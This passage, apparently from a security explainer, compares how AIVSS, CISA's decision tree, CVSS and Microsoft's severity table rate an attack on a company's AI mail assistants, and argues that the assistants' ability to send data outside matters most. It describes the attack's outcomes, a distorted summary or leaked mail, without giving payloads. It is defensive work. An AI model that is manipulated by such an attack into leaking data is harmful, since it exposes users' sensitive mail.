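The methods disagree about the trainee mainly because they use different facts. AIVSS and CISA's tree start from the flaw as the vendor would describe it, so their ratings barely reflect that this assistant can't leak anything. If the company counted that as strong mitigation, the AIVSS score would be 6.1. CVSS and Microsoft's table rate what the attack achieves here, which is at most a distorted summary. If a company rated that as a Low integrity impact, with a Low integrity requirement, the CVSS score would be 4.6 instead of 0.0.

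The assistant's ability to send anything out is the difference that changes the action. If the company removes that ability from the director's assistant, the CVSS score drops to 0.0, Microsoft's level to None and the draft tree's outcome to Scheduled, even though her mail is just as sensitive. If the company gives the ability to the trainee's assistant, Microsoft's level rises to Critical, but the CVSS score rises only to 5.7 and the draft tree's outcome stays at Scheduled.

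The company should first find out which assistants can send data outside the company, including by less obvious routes. It should then close those routes, starting with the assistants that have access to the most sensitive data. It can begin with the finance director's assistant this afternoon by requiring her approval for every outgoing message, without waiting for a patch, a CVE or an agreed score.
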